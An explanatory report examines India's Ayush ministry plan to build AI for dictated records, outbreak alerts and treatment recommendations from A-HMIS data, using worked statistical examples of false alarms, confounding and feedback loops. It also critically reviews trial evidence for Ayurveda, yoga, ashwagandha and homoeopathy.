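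Eight states told the ministry they had received 3,386 complaints through the portal by January 2026 and acted on 2,420. Maharashtra reported acting on all 1,024 of its complaints, but Madhya Pradesh reported acting on only 204 of 910. Software that found more advertisements would add to Madhya Pradesh's backlog unless the state also hired people to handle them.

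## Treatment recommendations learned from hospital records

The Ayush ministry plans an AI system that would learn from patients' records which treatment to recommend. Building it is one of the tasks in the IndiaAI Innovation Challenge, which began in January 2026, six months before the memorandum. In its guidelines for entrants, IndiaAI describes a system built on data from A-HMIS, which has expanded to more than 12,000 centres.

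Ayush doctors would dictate records in their own languages, and the system would turn them into structured data. It would also warn of disease outbreaks and write personalised plans of herbs, diet and yoga for conditions such as obesity, high blood pressure and kidney stones. Developers can compare a dictated record with what the doctor said, and they can check whether an outbreak followed an alert. Treatment advice is much harder to check, because nobody can see how the same patient would have done on a different treatment.

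### The competition

Companies, startups, universities, research institutes and individuals could enter, but only with a product already piloted or deployed. A jury may choose up to three teams for the Ayush task. Each gets ₹25 lakh (2.5 million rupees) to refine its software and pilot it with the ministry's guidance. The jury then reviews the pilots' progress, a security audit and how well the software connects to existing systems before picking a winner. The winner may receive a two-year contract worth up to ₹1 crore (10 million rupees).

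IndiaAI advertises a prize pool of ₹5.25 crore on the competition's page for the Ayush task, but this also covers two tasks for the ministry for small businesses, and Ayush teams could receive at most ₹1.75 crore. The contract has to pay for the staff who install, run and repair the software. Its ₹1 crore, spread over 12,000 centres, comes to about ₹830 per centre for the two years. That might support a central service, but it would not pay for someone to train the doctors at each clinic or find out what happened to their patients.

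The winner keeps the intellectual property and can sell the product outside government. IndiaAI and the ministry get a permanent free licence and the updated source code, so they could let independent researchers inspect how the system reaches its recommendations.

IndiaAI extended the deadline for entries from 22 February to 2 March. It gave no dates for the results, and as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have announced any pilot teams or a winner. The ministry's September statement, as Prokerala published it, listed the intended uses but did not name a team.

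### Dictated records

Suppose a doctor in Lucknow says in Hindi that a 52-year-old woman has a blood pressure of 150 over 95, sleeps badly and should take a certain powder twice a day. A speech-recognition model converts the speech into Hindi text, and a translation model may translate that into English. Another program enters the age, blood pressure, complaint and prescription in the right fields and matches the diagnosis to a standard code. The doctor then checks the result.

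A mistake at one step carries into the next. Ayush doctors also mix languages, for example by using Sanskrit names for medicines in a Tamil sentence, which is hard for a model trained on everyday speech.

Developers usually report a word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Every error counts equally, so dropping a harmless filler word raises the rate as much as changing "fifteen" to "fifty" in a dose. A useful test would count errors in medicines, doses and negations separately.

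Dictation is probably the most achievable part of the plan, and it could improve the data. Doctors who find typing slow might dictate details they would otherwise leave out, such as how severe an illness is or whether the last treatment helped.

### Outbreak alerts

The simplest way to detect an outbreak is to compare this week's number of cases with the number expected from past records. Suppose the clinics in a district normally see 16 patients a week with fever and a rash. If cases occur independently, the weekly count follows a Poisson distribution, and its standard deviation (a measure of its usual variation) is the square root of 16, or 4. A common rule is to raise an alert when the count is more than three standard deviations above the average, which here means above 28.

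Chance alone would push the count above 28 in about 0.2 per cent of weeks. A national system covering 750 districts and ten groups of symptoms would make 7,500 comparisons a week and produce about 16 false alarms. Real counts also vary with weather, festivals and holidays, so the true number would be higher.

The growth of A-HMIS can also cause false alerts. If twice as many clinics in the district started using it, recorded cases would rise from the expected 16 to 32 and trigger an alert, even if no more people than usual had fallen ill. Developers can reduce this problem by tracking cases as a share of all visits instead of their number.

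IndiaAI also suggests using a graph neural network to forecast where a disease will spread. In the model, each district is a point linked to others, perhaps its neighbours or places people often travel to. The model learns how a rise in cases in one district tends to precede a rise in linked districts. Training it requires data on many past outbreaks, and Ayush records may contain few.

It is unclear how much Ayush clinic records would add to India's existing outbreak warnings. The government uses AI to scan online news for clusters of symptoms, and has published more than 4,500 alerts this way since April 2022, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Transforming Healthcare Delivery Through Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Clinic records could reveal illnesses that never make the news. But people with severe diarrhoea may go to a conventional hospital first, so the Ayush records could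 miss an outbreak or show it late. The ministry could find out by running the software on old records and comparing its alerts with outbreaks that health officials later confirmed.

### Choosing a treatment

To recommend treatments, the system would combine Ayurvedic rules with the results of similar patients. The rules depend largely on prakriti, a patient's constitutional type, which practitioners regard as inborn. The seven types are vata, pitta, kapha, the three pairs of these, and a balance of all three. Practitioners associate pitta with heat, for example, so they may advise a pitta patient to avoid chillies and sour food.

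To use past results, the software would group patients by features such as age, diagnosis and other illnesses, then see which treatments were followed by improvement. IndiaAI lets the entrants decide how to combine these results with rules. One simple way is to treat a rule as evidence from a number of imaginary patients.

Suppose the rule is given the same weight as records of 20 patients, of whom 12, or 60 per cent, improved on the recommended herb. If the hospital records contain five similar patients and two of them improved, the combined estimate is (12 + 2) ÷ (20 + 5), or 56 per cent. If they contain 500 similar patients and 200 improved, it is (12 + 200) ÷ (20 + 500), or about 41 per cent. The rule has more weight than the records when there are few of them, and less as they accumulate. Someone still has to choose the 60 per cent figure, because the classical texts recommend treatments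 without giving success rates.

The system would then adjust its recommendations through reinforcement learning, a method in which software rates a choice higher after good results and lower after bad ones. IndiaAI wants it to use both doctors' feedback and patients' long-term outcomes. Doctors can respond within minutes, but their approval shows only that they liked the plan. A blood pressure reading six months later is better evidence of whether the treatment worked, but it is available only if the patient returns.

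### How far doctors agree on prakriti

A rule based on prakriti is only useful if doctors can identify a patient's type consistently. Researchers measure this consistency with a statistic called kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two doctors agree on 40 per cent of patients when guessing would produce 20 per cent, kappa is (0.40 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20), or 0.25.

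In *Interrater Reliability of Diagnostic Methods in Traditional Indian Ayurvedic Medicine* (2013), Kurande, Bilgrau and colleagues had 15 Ayurvedic doctors independently examine the same 20 healthy students. The average kappa for prakriti was 0.28, even though the researchers gave partial credit for similar answers, such as vata and vata-pitta. Only 12 of the 105 pairs of doctors agreed significantly more than random ratings would. With just 20 students, the test may have missed some pairs who agreed more than chance, but an average of 0.28 is still low. Agreement was worse for the pulse (0.07) and the coating of the tongue (0.17).

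Agreement was lower still among patients. In *Reliability of Ayurvedic Diagnosis for Knee Osteoarthritis Patients*, Kessler, Morandi and colleagues (2019) asked four physicians in Berlin to examine 30 people, and the physicians' agreement on prakriti was almost exactly what chance would produce (kappa 0.02). Three of the four had trained in conventional medicine in Europe and then taken courses in Ayurveda, so doctors with a full Indian degree might do better. The physicians reached 95 per cent agreement on the main diagnosis after discussion, but they all knew beforehand that the patients had osteoarthritis of the knee, which closely matches a single Ayurvedic diagnosis.

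Standard questions may help, since Kurande and colleagues found moderate agreement between the type that most of the 15 doctors chose and the type given by a questionnaire or a government-developed program. But agreement between the questionnaire and the program was only fair. The prakriti in a patient's record is also usually one doctor's opinion rather than the majority view of 15. The same patient could get a different plan at another clinic, and software trained on such records would learn from both plans.

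### Genes and machine learning

Poor agreement between doctors doesn't rule out a biological basis for prakriti. Researchers in a field called Ayurgenomics look for one by comparing the genes of people with different prakriti types.

Kurande and colleagues cite two early results. In 2005, Bhushan Patwardhan and colleagues reported that certain variants of an immune-system gene were missing from some prakriti types in a sample of 76 people. In 2011, Yogita Ghodke and colleagues studied CYP2C19, a gene that affects how the liver processes several conventional drugs, in 132 healthy people. They found the slow-acting form in 31 per cent of kapha people, 12 per cent of vata people and 9 per cent of pitta people. Most kapha people did not have the slow form, so even if larger studies confirmed the difference, a doctor who needed to know a patient's CYP2C19 type would do better to order the genetic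 test.

In the best-known study, Periyasamy Govindaraj and colleagues (2015) screened 3,416 healthy men and kept 262 whose prakriti was clearly vata, pitta or kapha. They found 52 genetic markers that differed between the types, and these markers separated the 262 men into the three groups.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers accepted a marker if the probability of it differing so much by chance was below 1 in 100,000. Their chip read about 900,000 markers, so about nine would pass by chance in a single comparison, or about 27 if they compared each pair of types. Geneticists normally use a threshold 200 times stricter. The separation into groups is also partly circular, because the researchers had picked the markers for differing among these same men. Predicting the prakriti of new people from their genes would be a better test. The researchers also left out 92 per cent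 of the men, which a clinic could not do with its patients.

Machine learning has worked better on physical and behavioural traits. In 2017, Pradeep Tiwari and colleagues analysed traits such as build, skin and appetite in 147 healthy people from western India, all with extreme vata, pitta or kapha types. An algorithm that was not given the doctors' labels found three clusters corresponding to the three types, and models trained on the labels also worked in a group from northern India. The traits seem to occur together in the way Ayurvedic texts describe, at least in clear-cut cases. But doctors assign prakriti from the same kinds of traits, so the models mainly learned to reproduce the doctors' method.

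None of these studies tested whether choosing a treatment by prakriti helps patients. To find out, researchers could randomly give some patients the plan meant for their own type and others the plan meant for a different type. If both groups did equally well, personalising by prakriti would add complexity without improving results.

### How the worse treatment can look better

The results of similar patients may not be a safer basis for advice than old rules, because doctors choose treatments for reasons that often affect the outcome too. The misleading link this creates between treatment and outcome is called confounding.

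Suppose A-HMIS held records of 2,000 patients with high blood pressure, half mild cases and half severe. Doctors gave treatment A mostly to the mild cases and treatment B mostly to the severe ones.

| | Treatment A: controlled | Treatment B: controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 640 of 800 (80%) | 170 of 200 (85%) |
| Severe cases | 60 of 200 (30%) | 280 of 800 (35%) |
| All cases | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) |

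B did better in both mild and severe cases. Yet a system that compared only the totals would recommend A by a margin of 25 points, because A's patients were less ill to begin with. If severity is the only relevant difference between the patients, giving everyone A would control blood pressure in 1,100 of the 2,000, and giving everyone B would control it in 1,200.

This happens with real data, including data on kidney stones, one of the conditions in the Ayush task. In 1986, C. R. Charig and colleagues in Britain compared open surgery with a less invasive operation. Open surgery succeeded in 78 per cent of patients and the less invasive operation in 83 per cent. But open surgery had the higher success rate for both small stones (93 against 87 per cent) and large ones (73 against 69 per cent). Its overall rate was lower because surgeons had used it more often for large stones, which are harder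 to treat.

### When severity is missing or wrong

If doctors had recorded severity, the software could compare mild cases with mild cases and show that B was better. Without that information, it would have only the totals in the bottom row of the table. Increasing the number of patients from 2,000 to 200,000 would not help, because the totals would still be about 70 and 45 per cent, and the wrong answer would have a smaller margin of error.

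Even small errors in recording severity can make the worse treatment look better. Suppose doctors record the wrong severity for one in ten patients on each treatment. Among patients recorded as mild, A would appear to work in 582 of 740 cases (79 per cent) and B in 181 of 260 (70 per cent). Among those recorded as severe, A would appear to work in 118 of 260 (45 per cent) and B in 269 of 740 (36 per cent). A would look better in both groups, although it is worse in both. In this example, an error rate of one in 20 is enough to reverse the result.

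The software might do better with the blood pressure reading than with a label such as "mild". But doctors also respond to things they may never write down, such as whether a patient looks frail, can afford the medicine or is already taking a conventional drug. Failing to record a conventional drug would be especially serious, because the software could attribute the effect of a tablet from another clinic to the Ayush treatment.

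### How feedback can reinforce the error

IndiaAI expects feedback to keep improving the recommendations. Whether it would depends on how doctors respond to them.

Suppose the software recommends A, and another 2,000 patients arrive, again half mild and half severe. Doctors follow the advice for most mild cases and give A to 900 of them. For severe cases they trust their own judgement and give A to only 200, as before. A would control blood pressure in 780 of its 1,100 patients (71 per cent), and B in 365 of its 900 (41 per cent). The gap would grow from 25 points to 30 even though neither treatment had changed, and the software would rank A even higher.

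New records could correct the error if doctors followed the advice equally often for mild and severe cases. If they gave A to 900 of each, it would work in 55 per cent of them, and B would work in 60 per cent of the remaining cases. But if the software added these results to the old records, A's overall success rate would still be higher, at 60 per cent compared with about 48 per cent for B. If every doctor always followed the advice, the software would get no new records of B.

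Reinforcement learning normally deals with this by exploring, or sometimes trying an option that does not currently look best. In a clinic, that would mean giving some patients a different treatment at random. This would be a good way to learn which treatment works, but it would also be an experiment on patients, so it should have their consent and an ethics committee's approval.

### What the competition measures

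The technical measures in IndiaAI's guidelines are mostly for classification, meaning how well software sorts cases into categories:

- **Accuracy** is the share of all cases that the software gets right.
- **Precision** is the share of its positive results that are correct.
- **Recall** is the share of actual positive cases that it finds.

The list also includes two summary measures built from the same kinds of counts, and the speed and cost of each answer. Precision and recall suit outbreak alerts well. Accuracy suits them less, because software that never raised an alert would be 99 per cent accurate if outbreaks occurred in one week out of 100.

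For treatment plans, it is hard to decide what counts as a correct answer. The easiest choice is whatever the doctor prescribed, since that is in the record, but then the software scores well by copying doctors. In the blood pressure example, three simple systems would perform as follows.

| System | Matches doctors' choices | Patients controlled, of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A for everyone | 50% | 1,100 |
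| A for mild cases, B for severe | 80% | 1,150 |
| B for everyone | 50% | 1,200 |

The system that copied doctors' usual choices would win on accuracy, while the one that helped the most patients would tie for last.

Developers could instead have the software predict whether a patient's blood pressure will come under control. But a program that used no information about treatment, and predicted success for every mild case and failure for every severe one, would be right for 1,470 of the 2,000 patients, or about 74 per cent.

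IndiaAI lists safety among its general criteria, and the jury can add other measures, so it could ask the pilot teams for patients' results. The published criteria don't require this, and a team could meet every technical criterion without showing that any patient benefited.

### Measuring the benefit to patients

The most reliable way to measure benefit is to assign treatments at random. If a computer had randomly split the 2,000 patients into two equal groups, each treatment would have had about 500 mild and 500 severe cases. A would have worked in about 55 per cent of patients and B in about 60 per cent, so B would have been correctly identified as the better treatment from the totals. Random assignment also tends to balance unrecorded factors, such as frailty and income, between the groups.

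To test the software itself, the ministry could randomly choose which clinics get it first and compare their patients' blood pressure with that of patients at clinics still waiting. Detecting an improvement from 55 to 60 per cent would take about 1,530 patients in each group if patients' results were independent. But patients at the same clinic tend to have similar results. With 50 patients per clinic and a typical allowance for that similarity (an intraclass correlation of 0.02), the total roughly doubles, to about 6,100 patients at 122 clinics. Those clinics are only 1 per cent of the centres using A-HMIS, but one team's ₹25 lakh would come to about ₹410 per patient, and the team also has to pay for its software.

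Such a trial would test whether the software improved the Ayush care these clinics provide, but not whether that care worked better than a standard blood pressure tablet. Researchers would also have to make sure that patients with dangerously high blood pressure got effective treatment whichever clinic they attended.

Where a trial is impractical, researchers can design a study of existing records to resemble one. They decide in advance which patients to include, follow everyone from the day the doctor chose a treatment, and compare patients with similar severity, age and other illnesses. They can also check an outcome that the treatment could not have affected, such as road accidents. If patients on one herb had fewer accidents than the patients they are compared with, the two groups probably differed in ways the records do not show.

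A-HMIS tracks medicine stocks, so researchers could use shortages to compare treatments. When a clinic ran out of medicine A, its doctors may have prescribed B to patients who would otherwise have received A, whether their illness was mild or severe. Comparing patients treated just before and just after A ran out would remove much of the confounding, but only if the clinic was otherwise running normally and enough doctors recorded the outcomes.

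### The comparison with CATCH

IndiaAI has set stricter conditions in its competition for cancer tools. *Cancer AI & Technology Challenge (CATCH) Grant Program*, the call for proposals for the first round in 2025, defines clinical validation as evaluating a tool in a real hospital against clinical benchmarks, with ethics approval, usability tests and documented results. Teams whose tools have not been validated this way must validate them as part of the project.

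| | Ayush task | CATCH, first round |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot funding | ₹25 lakh each for up to three teams | Up to ₹50 lakh each for up to ten teams |
| Further funding | Contract of up to ₹1 crore | Grant of up to ₹1 crore |
| Clinical partner | The ministry guides the pilot | Every team needs one |
| Ethics approval | Applicants submit it "if secured" | Required before any money is paid |
| Patient outcomes | Not among the listed measures | Second half of the grant covers measuring outcomes |
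| Reporting | Quarterly reports during the contract | Public case study and an anonymised dataset for AIKosh |

CATCH and the Ayush competition differ less on ethics at the application stage, when teams in both submit ethics approval only if they already have it. But IndiaAI then withholds CATCH teams' money until a hospital's ethics committee has approved the study. The Ayush competition's rules don't make ethics review a condition of payment, though its pilots may get a similar review, since the Press Information Bureau states that all AI deployment in health care follows the Indian Council of Medical Research's ethical guidelines.

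CATCH teams also have more help with testing. In February 2026, the council announced a partnership with IndiaAI, the National Cancer Grid, IIT Bombay and Ashoka University to design and run studies evaluating cancer AI, according to Ashoka's *A New Oncology Partnership of National Significance* (2026). Prokerala reported that one of the council's institutes is helping design the evaluation for the second round, which opened in December. No comparable arrangement is known for the Ayush task.

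Even so, CATCH does not require a randomised trial, and a tool could pass clinical validation without improving anyone's survival. This matters less for many cancer tools than it would for Ayush treatment plans. If software marks a suspicious area on a scan, a biopsy can usually show whether it was cancer. No laboratory test can show that a patient should have received a different herb, so evaluating a treatment recommender requires comparing patients' outcomes.

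## Can data and computing make Ayush evidence-based?

When the ministry announced the memorandum, Kavita Jain said that combining AI with Ayush would open "new avenues for evidence-based research", as IANS reported. Neither side explained the reasoning, but the terms suggest an argument with three premises:

1. Ayush institutions hold material that bears on which treatments work.
2. A lack of shared data and computing has kept researchers from making full use of it.
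3. AI analysis of the material can show which treatments work.

The first premise is true in a limited sense and the second is about half true. The third is mostly false for chronic illnesses, where treatments tend to have modest effects.

### Four kinds of evidence

People use the word "evidence" for very different things, and the history of one Indian shrub, sarpagandha (*Rauwolfia serpentina*), includes four of them.

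The first is that tradition recommends a remedy. Indian healers used sarpagandha root for snakebite and insanity, among other things. They could not have recommended it for high blood pressure as such, because nobody could measure blood pressure then. Deshmukh, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness and safety of Ayurvedic intervention in essential hypertension*, acknowledge that Ayurvedic texts do not refer directly to the condition. Modern practitioners match it to older diagnoses such as *raktagata vata*.

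Chemists provided the second kind in 1952, when they isolated an active compound, reserpine, from the root. An active compound may still fail as a medicine if the dose is too small or its side effects are too severe.

The third is that patients improved. In one study that Deshmukh and colleagues reviewed, systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) fell by an average of 30 mmHg in patients who took sarpagandha powder for 21 days. But the study had no untreated group. People often start treatment when their readings are unusually high, so later readings tend to be lower whatever they take.

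Only the fourth kind shows that the remedy caused the improvement. In a pooled analysis of four placebo-controlled trials with 237 patients, reserpine lowered systolic pressure by about 8 mmHg. The 30 mmHg fall came with the powder, not the purified drug, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but much of that fall may have had other causes.

### What old texts are worth

The best objection to the first premise is that a treatment's long use is weak evidence that it works. European doctors bled patients for about two thousand years, and most of those patients would have been better off without it.

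A supporter can reply that texts are useful for choosing what to test. Reserpine became a standard blood pressure drug. In China, a fourth-century recipe helped Tu Youyou's team extract artemisinin, now a leading malaria drug. Ayush institutions hold many such leads, so the first premise holds. But in both cases, researchers could establish the benefit only by testing the compound on patients, not by studying the texts more closely.

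### Yoga for back pain

Yoga for long-lasting back pain has some of the best trial evidence of any Ayush treatment. *Yoga for chronic non-specific low back pain* (2022), a review by the international medical research network Cochrane, covers 21 trials with 2,223 participants. After three months, people who did yoga rated their pain about 4.5 points lower on a 100-point scale than people who did no exercise. The reviewers considered 15 points the smallest difference that matters to patients. Back function was 1.7 points better with yoga on a 24-point scale, where the threshold was 5 points.

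No trial used a sham version of yoga, so participants knew what they were getting, and some may have reported less pain because they expected yoga to help. About 43 in 1,000 people doing yoga reported harm, usually worse back pain, compared with 9 in 1,000 who did no exercise. Yoga carried about the same risk as other back exercises and had about the same effect on function.

Li, Wen and Zhang (2026), in *Is yoga more beneficial than exercise-based interventions for patients*, pooled seven trials comparing yoga with other exercise. Yoga showed no clear advantage for pain or disability but did better on emotional wellbeing. Two of the seven have identical group sizes and average ages, so they are probably reports of the same trial.

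An international reader with a sore back could reasonably choose yoga. *Multidisciplinary expert consensus on clinical diagnosis and therapies for low back pain* (2026) weakly recommends it for people who like that kind of exercise and can find a teacher.

### Two Ayurvedic treatments

Deshmukh and colleagues work for the ministry's research council for Ayurveda. They found 44 studies of Ayurvedic treatment for high blood pressure, including 15 randomised trials, and pooled ten trials with 524 participants. Ayurveda did not lower blood pressure significantly more than placebo, and its results did not differ significantly from those of conventional drugs.

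The researchers took the second result as a sign that Ayurveda might be as good as the drugs, and wrote that five of the eight trials comparing them favoured Ayurveda. But in their own table, systolic pressure fell further on the conventional drug in six of the eight. For example, it fell by an average of 24.5 mmHg in patients taking amlodipine, compared with 16.4 mmHg in those taking a herbal mixture.

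The comparison with placebo is also hard to interpret. It combines trials of hibiscus extract, garlic tablets and the tuber of a climbing plant, and gives an average benefit of 2.63 mmHg. That looks far too low, because the table shows systolic pressure falling by about 2 to 29 mmHg more than on placebo, depending on the trial and product. The graphs' captions call the results "standardized", so the researchers may have reported a figure in a different unit as mmHg. The trials also disagree too much for one average to be of much use.

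The results for ashwagandha, a herb many people take for stress, look better. *The effect of Withania somnifera (Ashwagandha) on mental health symptoms* (Marchi, Grenzi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 14 trials with 713 people. In the 10 trials that measured anxiety, the herb reduced symptoms by an average of 1.62 standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.8 a large effect.

An effect twice that size is promising but also suspicious. One trial gave 12,000 mg a day, 20 times the median dose, and excluding that trial reduced the effect to 1.13. The researchers also found signs that unfavourable results had gone unpublished, and they rated the certainty of the evidence as low. The typical trial lasted eight weeks, and only 360 people took the herb across all the trials, too few to rule out rare harms such as the liver injuries doctors have reported.

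### Homoeopathy

In 2015, Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council assessed 176 studies of homoeopathy and found no reliable evidence that it worked for any illness. Supporters can point to a 2023 review by Harald Hamre and colleagues, who examined six earlier meta-analyses and concluded that homoeopathy did better than placebo overall.

That conclusion depends on which trials researchers published. In 2022, Gerald Gartlehner and colleagues reported that almost 38 per cent of homoeopathy trials registered since 2002 remained unpublished, and that 53 per cent of published trials had not been registered. If most of the unpublished trials found no benefit, an average of the published ones would favour homoeopathy even if the remedies did nothing.

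Patients may still benefit from seeing a homoeopath. A British trial, *Homeopathy has clinical benefits in rheumatoid arthritis patients ...* (2011), separated the effects of consultations and remedies in 83 people who continued their usual treatment. It found that patients benefited from the consultations but not from the remedies. A hospital database would normally record the remedy but not how long the homoeopath listened, so software trained on it could attribute the benefit to the remedy.

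### Common faults in the trials

The faults in Ayurvedic trials are mostly basic. If the doctor enrolling patients can find out which treatment the next patient will get, they can steer healthier patients towards the treatment they prefer. In the blood pressure review, at most one of the ten pooled trials had clearly prevented this. Three did not report keeping patients or staff unaware of who was getting which treatment. Of all 44 studies, 21 did not mention side effects, so readers cannot tell whether there were any.

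Researchers sympathetic to Ayurveda have also reported disappointing results. In *Ayurveda–modern medicine interface*, Chopra, Saluja and Tillu (2010) summarised their controlled trials of Ayurvedic arthritis medicines. The medicines appeared very safe but often failed to show a clear advantage.

The ministry's council still plans studies that cannot show whether a treatment caused patients to improve. *Effectiveness of Composite Ayurveda Regimen in a Black Box Design* (Makhija, Mata and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of rheumatoid arthritis in which everyone receives the same Ayurvedic regimen. "Black box" means that the researchers will judge the regimen as a whole. That is reasonable, but with no control group, they will not know how the patients would have done without it.

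### Would sharing and computing have helped?

More computing would not have fixed any of these faults. The council can add a control group without a GPU, and Deshmukh and colleagues did their statistics with RevMan, a program that runs on an ordinary computer.

The best reply is that shared data could correct some mistakes after the fact. Deshmukh and colleagues left studies out of their pooled analysis because the data were incomplete. If the original researchers had shared each patient's anonymised readings, reviewers might have included more trials, and outsiders could have checked whether that average of 2.63 was really in mmHg. Some laboratory research, such as simulating how a plant compound binds to a protein, also needs a lot of computing. So the second premise holds for shared trial data and some drug discovery, but hardly at all for judging whether patients benefit.

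### The case for individualised treatment

Many Ayurvedic practitioners argue that standard trials are unfair to their medicine. They tailor treatment to each patient and may change it at the next visit, so a trial that gives everyone the same pill tests something a good practitioner would not do. On this view, it is unsurprising that the fixed formula in *Randomized double blind trial of an ayurvedic plant derived formulation* did not do significantly better than placebo against rheumatoid arthritis, except on joint swelling.

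Ram Manohar, research director of an Ayurvedic institute in Coimbatore, made a version of this argument at an international congress. According to the proceedings, *Advent of a Link between Ayurveda and Modern Health Science*, he said research must preserve Ayurveda's holism, but he also presented a trial showing that researchers can individualise treatment in a double-blind design.

### The rheumatoid arthritis trial

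*Double-blind, randomized, controlled, pilot study comparing classic ayurvedic medicine, methotrexate* (2011) reports a 36-week trial of 43 patients. The researchers randomly assigned them to Ayurveda, methotrexate (a standard drug for the disease) or both.

Ayurvedic doctors could choose from 148 formulations and change the prescription as they went along. The formulations were decoctions, powders, pills, herbal wines, jams and oils. The researchers made a placebo for each form, so a patient in the methotrexate group could receive an individual prescription filled entirely with placebos. Patients in the Ayurveda group took a methotrexate placebo. Neither the patients nor their doctors were supposed to know which medicines were real.

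| | Methotrexate | Ayurveda | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 14 | 12 | 17 |
| Improved by at least 20% on a standard arthritis measure | 86% | 100% | 82% |
| Average fall in disease activity score | 2.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Adverse events | 174 | 112 | 176 |
| Adverse events per patient | 12.4 | 9.3 | 10.4 |

None of the differences in the main results was statistically significant, and the researchers called the treatments "approximately equivalent" within the limits of a pilot study. That was generous, because the trial was so small that either treatment could be much better than the other. With 12 patients, a 100 per cent response is compatible with a true rate as low as about 74 per cent. The 86 per cent response to methotrexate is compatible with a true rate from about 57 to 98 per cent.

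A committee of German rheumatology experts made the same criticism in *Recommendations of the committee on complementary medicine and nutrition in ayurvedic medicine*. It added that the analysis left out 18 randomised patients, and that methotrexate did significantly better at 24 weeks on the stricter measure of 70 per cent improvement. No group received placebos alone, so the trial also cannot show how many of the Ayurveda patients would have improved anyway.

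The trial did succeed as a test of method, though. A larger trial with the same design could show whether individualised Ayurveda works, but not which of the 148 formulations were responsible for any benefit.

A more recent trial used a fixed regimen. Sethi, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy Of Ayurvedic Treatment Versus Placebo, Each In Combination With Methotrexate*, enrolled 140 people in the first year of rheumatoid arthritis. All took methotrexate, and half also took four Ayurvedic medicines in sequence. After 20 weeks, 91 per cent of the Ayurveda group had improved by at least 20 per cent, compared with 71 per cent of the placebo group. Remission was also more common in the Ayurveda group (49 per cent against 34 per cent), but that difference could have been due to chance.

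This is among the more promising results for Ayurveda, and it counts slightly against the view that fixed regimens miss the point. It comes from a conference abstract and covers only the 130 patients who finished the trial. One of the medicines was castor oil, a laxative, so some patients may have guessed their group, although stomach and bowel complaints were about as common on placebo. Another hospital should repeat the trial.

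### Why records are a poor substitute

The argument from individualised treatment also weakens the third premise. If each patient's treatment is too particular for researchers to average results in a trial, software cannot learn much by averaging the results of "similar patients" in A-HMIS, so supporters can reasonably defend either the argument or the premise, but not both.

Confounding is also a problem with hospital records. A supporter could reply that some effects are too large for it to matter. Doctors could see without a randomised trial that insulin saved children with type 1 diabetes, who had almost always died without it. If an Ayush medicine had such an effect, it might well be visible in A-HMIS data.

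But the effects in the better trials are much smaller. An analyst looking for a 4.5-point change in pain would have to be sure that it did not come from differences between patients in age, income, expectations and other treatment, some of them unrecorded.

### The ministry and its critics

In its reply to Parliament, the Ministry of Ayush said that two digital systems, the Ayush Research Portal and NAMASTE, supported evidence-based research. None of the steps it listed towards "scientific validation" was a clinical trial.

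Doctors' organisations have asked for trials. In October 2020, the health minister released a protocol recommending Ayurveda and yoga for mild COVID-19. The Indian Medical Association, then led by Rajan Sharma, asked whether double-blind studies supported it, and said that if none did, the minister was calling placebos drugs. Cyriac Abby Philips, the liver specialist who reported deaths after ashwagandha use, is a prominent critic of Ayurveda and homoeopathy, and objects to their theories as well as their products.

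Some criticism comes from inside Ayurveda. In a 2022 essay, Kishor Patwardhan, who teaches it at Banaras Hindu University, admitted that he had spent years reading modern physiology into ancient texts. He wanted colleges to stop teaching what was plainly outdated. An AI model trained on these modern reinterpretations would repeat them fluently.

### WHO and the "global model"

In February 2026, the Press Information Bureau said that WHO had recognised Ayush Grid and Ayurgenomics, the study of genes and prakriti, "as a global model for integrating AI with traditional knowledge". This supposed recognition came from the July 2025 brief on AI in traditional medicine that WHO and ITU produced in partnership with WIPO.

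The brief does not use the phrase "global model". It commends India, Brazil, China, Japan and South Korea for their digital efforts. The passage on India mentions online consultations and digital literacy but no AI system. Ayush Grid appears only in the title of a reference. A short entry on Ayurgenomics describes the project's aims and cites a 2008 paper.

India features often in the WHO brief, with entries on plant identification and the Traditional Knowledge Digital Library. But other organisations could make similar claims. TCIM Americas VHL's *WHO publication highlights the use of AI in Traditional Medicine* reports that the brief also recognised that organisation's online library. The ministry did not call India's work a "global model" in its reply to Parliament two months before the government's statement.

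The ministry helped fund the brief and was closely involved in preparing it. The project followed a proposal from India, according to The Week's *India's Ayush 'innovations' featured in WHO's brief on AI in traditional medicine* (2025). Of the 36 outside experts whom WHO thanks, 21 worked at Indian institutions, including 16 at the All India Institute of Ayurveda. WHO reviewed the experts' declarations and found no conflicts of interest. Praise in the brief is still weaker evidence than praise from an independent body, though the ministry's involvement doesn't make the brief wrong.

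The brief is more cautious about evidence than the government's summary suggests. WHO and ITU warn that poor data on traditional medicine pose a "huge risk" because models trained on them may produce inaccurate statements. They found little or no evidence in some areas, including comparisons of the same drug across different medical systems. They also say AI should not compromise the "fundamental principles" of traditional medicine. That is reasonable when AI is used for translation but odd when it is used for research, which must be able to show that a principle is false.

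The brief also covers data sovereignty, the right of a person or group to control their own data. It describes how Māori, First Nations and other Indigenous peoples are trying to make consent collective and challenging the idea that governments alone should have authority over such data. None of its examples of community control is Indian. Its main Indian example is the government's digital library, which it suggests could also be useful for training AI.

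### The modest case

The officials could much more easily defend a weaker version of their argument, that AI can help researchers choose what to test and make the tests cheaper.

Suppose the research councils have 100 candidate remedies, ten of which work, and can afford ten trials. If they choose at random, they will test one effective remedy on average. Now suppose software analyses the texts, laboratory results and patient records, and flags six of the ten that work along with 18 of the 90 that don't. Only a quarter of the flagged remedies work, but ten trials chosen from that list would include an average of 2.5 effective ones, more than twice as many as random choice.

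AI could also speed up reviews. Deshmukh and colleagues narrowed 22,321 search results to 44 studies, and accepted only papers in English. Current language models can do much of that sorting, and reviewers could use them to include studies in Hindi or Tamil.

WHO and ITU add that AI can improve trials by suggesting suitable patients, doses and outcomes, though they cite no example. They also propose using AI to generate synthetic data where real data are scarce. Data on invented patients may help to test software but cannot show whether a medicine works.

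Good records may save more money than AI. In 2013, Scandinavian researchers reported a trial that used an existing register to enrol and follow 7,244 heart attack patients. The trial cost only about $300,000 beyond normal care and showed that a common way of removing clots did not reduce deaths in the first month.

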